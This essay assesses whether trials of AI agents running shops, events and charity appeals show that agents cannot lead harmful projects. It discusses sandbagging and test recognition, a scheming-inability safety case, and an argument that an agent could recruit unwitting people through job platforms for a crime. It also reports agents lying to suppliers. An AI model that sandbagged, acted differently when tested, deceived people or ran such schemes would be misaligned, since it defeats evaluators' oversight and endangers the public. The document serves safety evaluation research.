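METR suggests that evaluators check whether their methods would uncover a hidden ability by testing them on "password-locked" models, which are trained to do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators then try to restore the model's performance without the password. If a method can't recover an ability that they know is there, its failure to find an ability in another model is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

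Training a model on the task can remove sandbagging, but training it to copy people may not bring out its best work. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to copy a careful event organizer might likewise never try writing to hundreds of strangers at once. Developers could reward the agent for results instead, but this takes many attempts, and each real event takes days or weeks, so they would probably have to use simulated volunteers and then check that the agent's methods work on people.

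Sandbagging was probably rare in the trials of early 2025, since a model had no obvious reason to lose money on tungsten cubes on purpose. It is harder to dismiss for newer models. By late 2025, according to Tekofsky, agents in the Village more often assumed that they were in training or being tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 later recognized Vending-Bench 2. A model that recognizes a test can behave differently there than it would elsewhere, though recognition alone is not evidence of sandbagging.

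### The trials against the standard

The table compares the main trials with the steps these guidelines recommend.

| Step | Vending-Bench | Office shops | AI Village events and appeals | San Francisco shop and Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools suited to the task | Yes, for a simulated business | Few at first, many more later | Mostly general computer tools | Tools for running a business; Mona could ask for more |
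| Training for the task | None reported | None | None for events or appeals | None reported |
| Repeated attempts | Five runs per model in the first version | Several shops, but no repeats under fixed conditions | One attempt per team and goal | One of each |
| Selection of the best result or version | Scores are averages | Andon Labs kept revising the set-up | No systematic selection | Luna's model changed during the trial |
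| Repair of avoidable failures | Not within a run | Staff intervened and later added tools | Staff and visitors intervened | Staff intervened |
| Check for sandbagging | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic calls Project Vend a free-form experiment, and Tekofsky describes the Village's results as existence proofs. The field trials were not designed to find the upper limit of the models' abilities, so a developer who cited them to argue that a model is unable to do something would have to supply most of the steps in that argument.

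### What the people who ran the trials blamed

Anthropic was more confident that the first shop's mistakes came from missing scaffolding than from training for helpfulness. It proposed firmer prompts and regular reflection on how the business was doing, and suggested that developers might eventually train a model by rewarding sound business decisions.

Several of the shop's failures look spurious by METR's definitions. For example, one line in the prompt could have given Claudius the correct Venmo account. The discounts may also be spurious failures, because a helpful assistant agrees to requests more often than a good shopkeeper should, and METR's examples include cases where the best behavior for a company's main product is a poor fit for the test.

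Quoting prices without research is closer to a tradeoff, since the compulsory checks that later reduced the problem also meant longer waits. Claudius agreed that the discount codes made little sense but brought them back within days, which looks more like a real failure. Software could have blocked the codes, but that would have fixed only one of the many decisions an agent has to remember.

Tekofsky gives several reasons why the Village may understate what its agents could do. Its scaffold lets them do almost anything a person can do on a computer, but isn't designed for any one task. An agent that could send email with a simple command may struggle to click through Gmail. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't list a product for most of two weeks because it kept misclicking. It recorded these errors as system faults, which led it to treat later misclicks the same way.

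The agents also held one another back. Gemini's complaints about broken software made other agents doubt their own computers, and each agent lost more than eight hours to a mailing list that o3 had imagined. In a few experiments by AI Digest, a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group. So a poor result from a team of four doesn't show that the best agent would have done poorly alone.

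Working together sometimes helped, though. In a contest to play the most games, agents told each other which games they were beating, and agents that copied those choices scored higher than they would have alone. To draw out the models' full ability, an evaluator would have to test agents both alone and together and use the better arrangement.

### Why the office shop improved

The possible causes of the office shop's later success have different implications for an inability argument based on the first shop.

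| Possible cause | What it would mean for the first result | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | The result may have been accurate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but soon went out of date | Run a newer model with the old tools and prompts |
| Better tools and prompts | The result understated what Sonnet 3.7 could do | Run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and prompts |
| Less demanding customers | The task became easier, even if the agent did not improve | Bring in new customers |

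The Wall Street Journal's trial provided new customers, but its second version of the agent had both a newer model and new tools, so the newsroom could not separate their effects. Andon Labs could separate them by running the old and new models with each of the old and new scaffolds, four combinations in all. That would also show whether Sonnet 3.7 could use the new tools, since a weak model may gain little from a customer database that a stronger one uses well.

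The Village allows a partial comparison between models because its agents work in the same general set-up. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches in a tournament while Sonnet 3.7 played 8. In another project, Opus made 18 digital museum exhibits and Sonnet made 8. Better models can therefore work about twice as fast without a new scaffold, though the Village had only one copy of each model, each with its own accumulated notes. Improving only the prompt also helped in the Village, where one line stating the goal raised a candidate leader's test score.

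Claude-based agents could do better with the models and tools of 2025 than the shop's early losses suggested. Anthropic reports that Claudius became much better at honest business, such as finding goods and setting profitable prices, but remained easy to trick. An inability argument based on its gullibility would have held up longer than one based on its bad pricing. But that argument would have to show that the people around a harmful project would try to trick the agent.

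### The same model with someone to talk to

The charity appeal of April 2026 seems to understate its agents' ability to raise money. The team, which included Claude Opus 4.6, raised $510 from 17 donors. In an experiment published two months later, the same model was far better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the donation experiment, Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Software assigned each listener to a text conversation with either a canvasser or the model. Afterwards, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Another group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, to show how much people would give without being persuaded.

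Compared with that group, listeners gave about 21 pence more after talking to the model and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The model's effect was about three times as large, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The model raised more partly because more people donated and partly because donors gave larger amounts.

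The other three experiments tested whether conversations changed people's views on political issues. The models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write at human speed and length. Without those limits, the models replied in less than a second with nearly 300 words on average, while the debaters wrote about 54.

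Hackenburg and colleagues did much more to draw out their models' ability than the Village did. They used persuasion strategies that earlier research had found effective, and chose Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because it had done best in their previous studies. The model also had only one job, while the Village's agents had to build a campaign, find an audience and wait for approval before contacting people.

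Above all, the experiment gave the model people who would listen. The participants were paid, had agreed to take part, and in the donation study typically stayed for about ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that a persuasive model may be unable to reach the people it is meant to persuade. In the Village, most of the people who might have donated never began a conversation.

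So the appeal's weak results are poor evidence that Opus 4.6 lacks persuasive ability, and somewhat better evidence that these agents had trouble finding an audience under the Village's rules. A person with a customer list or an advertising budget could supply that audience for the model.

The experiment has its own limits as evidence of leadership. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, and researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Political views shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale immediately after a conversation with a model, but the effect was about 2 points among people surveyed again five to ten months later. A leader who needs help for months would have to keep talking to people, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations maintain the effect.

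### When people rescue the agent

The trials could also make the agents look more capable than they were. Staff told the Village's agents to choose a park, visitors corrected their links, and people at Andon Labs stopped some of Claudius's worst purchases. Without this help, an agent might have failed outright.

A helper who fixes only some of an agent's mistakes can greatly improve the result. Suppose a project has five steps, and an agent working alone has an 80% chance of completing each. It completes the whole project about 33% of the time. If a helper fixes half of the failed steps, the chance at each step rises to 90%, and the project succeeds about 59% of the time.

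Whether these results support a claim that an agent is unable to cause harm depends on how much help it would have in doing so. If it would have to work in secret, with no staff watching and no friendly visitors, its success in a public trial overstates what it could do. Failure despite generous help, as with Andon Labs' seven vending machines in 2025, is even stronger evidence of inability.

The claim that the agents lack an ability is weaker if a criminal partner could give them the same help they had in the trials. The relevant ability is then that of the agent and its partner together, so the successes achieved with help count fully as evidence of it.

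Some rescues repair failures that METR would call spurious. Its guidelines allow evaluators to fix these failures and continue, or to count the run as a success. A broken link would probably qualify, since software can check links automatically. But a person who keeps choosing the agent's strategy is providing some of the leadership, so counting that run as a success would overstate the agent's ability.

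It also matters who arranged the help. METR's wider evaluation protocol (2024) covers AI systems that obtain human assistance themselves, for example by hiring or manipulating people. Schiavo's work therefore counts as part of the agents' achievement at the first event, where they recruited her, but much less so at the second.

To measure the effect of rescues, researchers could record every intervention, who made it and whether the agent had asked for it. They could then repeat the task with no help, with help only on request, and with a partner who wants the project to succeed. The results with that partner would come closest to what a criminal could achieve with the agent.

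### What a series of failures can prove

Suppose elicitation has been thorough and the agent still fails. The number of failures limits how confident anyone can be that it would fail again. If its true chance of success in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this is still at least 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate:

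upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The Village's agents tried once in 2025 to bring 100 people together in person and fell short. That single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. Five failures in five runs, the number of runs each model had in the first Vending-Bench, would still be compatible with a success rate of nearly 50%.

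A bound of 5% may be too high. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Someone running an online fraud could easily make 20 attempts, while someone who needed forty accomplices might get only one attempt. The acceptable bound therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone stopped them.

The calculation also requires evaluators to define success in advance. If they see one success in the first 59 runs, the upper bound rises to about 8%, and they might be tempted to keep running the test until the bound looks acceptable. METR allows further runs but asks evaluators to correct for stopping early, because checking repeatedly gives them more chances to get a reassuring result by luck.

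Running GPT-6 Sol through 59 simulated years of Vending-Bench 2 would cost about $6,100 at the price Andon Labs reported. The budgets alone for 59 events like the one in June 2026 would total $59,000, and organizing them one after another would take Schiavo more than a year. Researchers can run enough repetitions only for tasks much smaller than the ones they ultimately care about.

Repeating a trial also doesn't fix a bad scaffold. If the email tool silently loses every message, all 59 runs will fail for the same reason. The formula would then put the success rate with the faulty tool below 5%, but the rate might rise to 50% with working email. Copies that share notes or deal with the same customers aren't independent either, because one false memory or one persistent prankster could spoil all of them.

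Even a well-run series of trials therefore covers only the model, scaffold and conditions that the researchers tested. A newer model could do better, and so could the same model with new tools. Conditions change too, as they did when AI Digest closed the Village's chat to visitors.

### How quickly the results expire

Published evaluations often test models weaker than the best ones people can use. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best publicly available model at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. That gap is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's 7.9-point lead over Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first office shop.

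The size of that lag is uncertain because most papers do not give the dates of their tests. Among 746 papers that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Anthropic and AI Digest avoided much of this problem by testing recent models and publishing quickly. But a reader who cites the first shop in late 2026 as evidence of what AI can do is describing a model from early 2025.

Developers can't assume that a past trend will hold until the next test. AISI had estimated how fast models were becoming able to reliably complete longer cyber tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the trend, completing nearly all of even the longest tasks in the set. The longest would take a person 12 hours, so the tasks were too short to show the models' limits.

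Under METR's protocol, evaluators should adjust a model's score for improvements they expect after the test, including further elicitation. Redwood Research suggests repeating evaluations as scaffolds and training methods improve. A company that keeps a model on its own secure servers can restrict access if a later test finds a dangerous ability. It cannot take back published weights, so before publishing them, its argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities would have to allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

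## Whether small, harmless tasks say anything about dangerous leadership

Leading a conspiracy looks harder than running a small office shop. Both involve finding people, giving them work and managing money, but a conspirator must also hide the project and keep helpers who could go to prison. An agent that loses money selling snacks, even with friendly staff stocking the shelves, seems unlikely to manage forty people in a crime.

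Testing on easier tasks is an accepted part of an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to test a model on easier versions and component parts of a dangerous task. If the model manages only an easy version, the difference in difficulty between that version and the dangerous task is a "margin of safety". The margin has to be wide because somebody may later build a better scaffold than the ones the developers tried.

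### When an easy task can stand in for a hard one

Failure at an easy task implies failure at a hard one if the hard task needs every ability that the easy one needs, at the same level or higher. An agent's chance of success at the hard task then cannot exceed its chance at the easy one. This condition has to hold for every realistic way of doing the hard task, because otherwise the agent might succeed in a way that avoids the ability it lacks.

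Suppose running a shop requires an agent to find suppliers, set prices and refuse discounts. The agent has a 90% chance of managing each of the first two but only a 20% chance of managing the third. If the chances are independent, it succeeds about 16% of the time. Now suppose a fraud also requires finding suppliers, plus two tasks that sound much harder, and the agent has a 50% chance of managing each of those. It succeeds at the fraud about 22% of the time. The fraud looks harder, but the agent does better at it because it doesn't have to refuse discounts.

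Clymer and colleagues' method uses easier tasks that are versions or parts of the dangerous one. Running a business from a fridge is a different kind of task from leading a conspiracy. Organizing a surprise party would be closer, since several people have to keep a secret and any of them might let it slip.

A proxy task can also be useful without resembling the harmful task, if success at one reliably predicts success at the other. Goemans and colleagues allow for this, but expect developers to show the link with experiments or expert judgment. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that results on safe proxy tasks do not always predict what happens in real situations. It proposes that researchers describe tasks along several dimensions, measure how similar they are, and check that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before relying on it. Results from simulated shops give some reason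 for doubt. GPT-5.5 made good money on Vending-Bench 2 but went bankrupt twice in *E-Commerce Bench*, so its results in one shop did not predict its results in the other very well.

For comparison, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. It said the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation, and that tests showed it did not have both. Six outside reviewers examined this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether each set of results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The stealth results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly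 supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

The same question applies to the shop run from an office fridge. Suppose a model unable to lead a harmful project would lose money on the shop 90% of the time, and a model able to lead one would still lose money 60% of the time, because customers play tricks and the tools are poor. Someone who began 50% confident that the model was unable should move to 60% after seeing the losses. These probabilities are invented, and Barrett and colleagues left such figures out of their main text because they are so subjective. Unlike DeepMind's tests, which were designed to measure stealth, the shop was not designed to measure leadership of any kind.

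### Hard for people, easy for a model

Different tasks are difficult for models than for people, and people rely on human experience when they judge that a conspiracy is harder to run than a shop. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles. Models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, even though the words were clearly in their vocabulary and over 80% of people found them.

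AI models can also solve problems that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, each puzzle had three human judgments, and all three were wrong on 43 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those. The researchers inspected them and found no single explanation.

Still, models in the Dutch study generally did better on puzzles that people found easy. Aya Expanse 32B, for instance, was right 17.8% of the time when all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% when all three were right. So if a model fails at a task that people find easy, that is some evidence that it will fail at one they find hard, but the exceptions are too common for a safety case to rely on this.

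Word puzzles are very different from leadership, and nobody has made the same comparison for tasks such as recruiting or delegating. The trials suggest that the results would be surprising there too. Claude Opus 4.6 was more effective than professional canvassers at persuading strangers to give money, a task many people would find hard and unpleasant. Four older agents could not work out in four days that their mailing list had never existed, a question a human organizer would hardly ever face.

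A model might also reach a harmful result in a way no person would. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an argument that relies partly on a model's inability to act stealthily. It lists among the unresolved objections that a model may get around oversight by non-human means and that it has more opportunities to act than an employee does. The paper finds a strong case for dropping the inability part of the argument.

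The obvious advantage AI agents have over human leaders is the number of people they can contact. An agent that persuades only one stranger in a hundred would be a very poor recruiter by human standards, but it would have five helpers after 500 conversations. One limit is that its messages may not arrive. Agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and only a few dozen arrived.

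### Whether niceness explains the failures

Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness caused many of the office shop's problems. If so, the losses partly reflect the model's inclinations rather than its abilities, and a model trained for other aims might not give away tungsten cubes.

Newer models have already been less nice in simulation, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers to get lower prices. But Seymour Cash, the shop's CEO agent, stayed lenient despite its instructions to put profit first. Changing the instructions was not enough to make that model strict, though further training might have been.

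Niceness also doesn't explain many of the failures, such as inventing a payment account or forgetting the agent's own employee handbook. A developer could review the trials and ask whether a more selfish agent would have made each mistake. Such an agent probably would not have offered the discounts, approved the days off or paid the generous wages, but it would still have had false memories and lost records. These are the failures that could support an inability argument, though a human partner, or software that keeps accurate records, could partly correct them.

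Claudius was trained to refuse some requests as well as to be helpful, and it did refuse orders for sensitive items. A developer may reasonably count such refusals as evidence that a model is safe. But they belong to what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, which has to show that the model would keep refusing, and a shop's losses don't help show that.

### Customers who play and followers who believe

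Most people in the trials knew they were dealing with an AI, and many treated it as a game. Journalists forged board minutes to get free snacks, and visitors to the Village asked busy agents for pictures of cats. Committed followers would instead check an order before it went out, remind the leader about unanswered messages and quietly fix a bad plan. With that help, an agent that led poorly in the trials might lead well enough.

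The agents' openness about being AI attracted pranksters, but it also attracted many of their donors, customers and guests. An agent working in secret would lose both groups.

An agent that starts alone must also win over committed followers first, which none of the agents did in any lasting way. The objection is stronger when an existing group puts an agent in charge of its planning, because the group brings its own loyalty and skills. Such a group may be dangerous even without the agent, so a risk assessment would have to estimate how much the agent adds. Researchers could measure this by giving some harmless groups an agent as coordinator and leaving others to organize themselves. None of the shops, events or appeals included that comparison.

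### Nothing at stake

The agents' successes are weak evidence of how they would manage people under pressure, because nobody in the trials risked arrest, had to keep a dangerous secret or faced an opponent with more at stake than a free bag of chips. An agent that brought 23 people to a park might still be unable to keep three people together once one of them is frightened. A barista who thought Mona's orders were silly put the surplus on a shelf for customers to laugh at, but an accomplice who lost faith in a leader might go to the police.

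Low stakes also made people forgiving. Luna's employees got paid whatever Luna did, and they could laugh about its mistakes. In a criminal group, one invented meeting or one message to the wrong person might end the project. This is the best reason to expect similar failures in dangerous projects, since an agent that confuses its own records would be at least as unreliable when mistakes have serious consequences.

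### What harmful coordination would demand

The table lists six things that a long harmful project with several human helpers would probably require, and the trial that came closest to testing each.

| Demand | Closest trial | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Luna and Mona hired paid staff; Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a host for the park event | A purpose that most people would refuse to serve |
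| Secrecy | None; Luna did not tell some job applicants that it was an AI | Any plan that helpers had to hide |
| Commitment under risk | None; Schiavo came to the park after three unanswered emails | Any danger to the helper |
| Replacing defectors | None with people; agents covered for a silent colleague at the 2026 event | A helper who left or changed sides |
| Handling money | The office shops, Andon Market and the café | Payments without a human company's accounts and checks |
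| Recovering from setbacks | The venue search in 2025; the late deliveries in Vending-Bench | Setbacks caused by someone trying to stop the project |

The trials provide almost no evidence for or against AI agents' ability to maintain secrecy, sustain commitment under risk or replace defectors. No agent attempted these tasks, so a developer could not cite the trials as evidence that agents fail at them.

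The agents did attempt the other three. They recruited fairly well, so that row does not support the inability argument. They handled money badly, but a harmful project does not have to make a profit. The inference is most likely to hold for recovering from setbacks, since almost any project that lasts for months will run into trouble. Some agents from early 2025 abandoned a simulated business over a late delivery. It is reasonable to conclude that those models, working alone in that scaffold, could not have kept a difficult conspiracy going for half a year. But newer models now run a simulated business for a full year, and the conclusion does not apply to an agent with a human partner who could tell it to check again the next day.

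The list also assumes that the helpers know what they are part of. But Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent could hire people through online job platforms and give each of them one small, innocent-looking task, so that only the agent knows the whole plan. Criminal law calls a person used in this way an "innocent agent". Such a helper has no secret to keep and no reason to be afraid, so the AI agent would need much less of the leadership that the trials failed to test.

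Krook makes a legal argument without an experiment, but parts of the arrangement exist. On the platform RentAHuman, agents post jobs for people. One agent asked for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Some users have called the platform a scam, and it may not be able to supply many reliable workers. A man did assemble a gym for the agent Bengt, which is better evidence that people will do such jobs.

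An agent committing a crime needs less loyalty from helpers who don't know the plan, but those helpers can't notice that the plan is failing or suggest a better way, so the agent has to foresee more by itself. Odd requests may also make them suspicious, and platforms keep records of who paid whom. An agent that sends its host the slides 22 minutes before an event would probably struggle with a plan whose parts have to fit together exactly, though this would matter much less for a plan with only one or two parts.

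### How much leadership is enough

The first premise needs a danger threshold, and developers may set it too high. For its case, DeepMind set the threshold at the stealth of the most skilled humans, reasoning that ordinary oversight prevents everyone else from doing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth, because people with privileged access made the mistakes and the usual controls failed.

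CrowdStrike is the better counterexample. The reviewers counted an incident as severe if it cost more than $1 billion, killed 100 to 1,000 people or caused thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was too small to qualify. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show how much skill a deliberate attack takes, but they do show that access can matter more than skill. The same may be true of leadership. An agent that already directs the staff of an important service would have to do less persuading to cause damage than one that has to recruit strangers.

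The evidence from groups that set out to do harm is mixed. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had money, its own scientists and a commanding leader. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, describes its biological program as the most extensive by a non-state group discovered up to that time, but the program failed. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the group turned to violence after failing to gain influence in elections. Its biological attacks in 1990 went unnoticed, and another in 1993 injured nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), examines the program's difficulties with the help of key insiders.

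This supports the intuition that harmful projects are hard. If obedience, money and trained staff were not enough for that program, an agent that cannot keep a shop open on a graduation day seems far from the threshold. But Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the group. In March 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground. According to Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, which is severe harm by the reviewers' definition. Anyone who had judged the group by its record up to 1993 would have badly underestimated it, and an agent's early failures could mislead in the same way.

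Weak leadership can itself make a group more harmful. Abrahms and Potter argue in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015) that militant groups with poor central control are more likely to attack civilians. They found this pattern among groups in the Middle East and North Africa, and found that groups in the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region became much less selective in their violence after drone strikes weakened their leadership. Their detailed case study is the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising known as the Second Intifada. Pressure on its leaders left low-level members free to attack civilians, which they already had reasons to do.

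Such attacks may not serve the group's aims. Abrahms points out in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) that they tend to make governments less willing to give way. A group can therefore fail by its leaders' standards and do more harm to everyone else. An agent's habit of approving requests would be no protection if it were in charge of people who were already armed and angry.

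However, the finding is about whom groups attack, not how much they can accomplish. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) argues that leaders are critical to holding alliances between militant groups together, and earlier research links cooperation between groups to greater capability and lethality. Good leadership probably makes large, coordinated harm more likely, while poor leadership makes it easier for members to do harm that nobody planned.

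Whether a novice manager's skill would be enough therefore depends on the harm. Getting one person to do one errand may take less skill than that. A novice nominally in charge of willing, violent followers could allow serious harm by failing to restrain them. A novice would probably fail at running a long technical program like Aum's. Aum's own leader largely failed at it, despite having far more authority than any agent in the trials.

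These judgments cannot be quantified from historical cases, because researchers mostly study groups that hurt people or that the police uncovered. Many badly led groups must have fallen apart without leaving a record, so counting only the known cases would make poor leaders look more dangerous than they are. Clymer and colleagues also recommend accepting a much lower probability for the worst outcomes. For those outcomes, a developer would have to show that a model is well below even a cautious estimate of the threshold.

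All these cases involve human followers. But AI agents coordinated with one another in incidents in 2026, so some serious harms may not require an agent to lead people.
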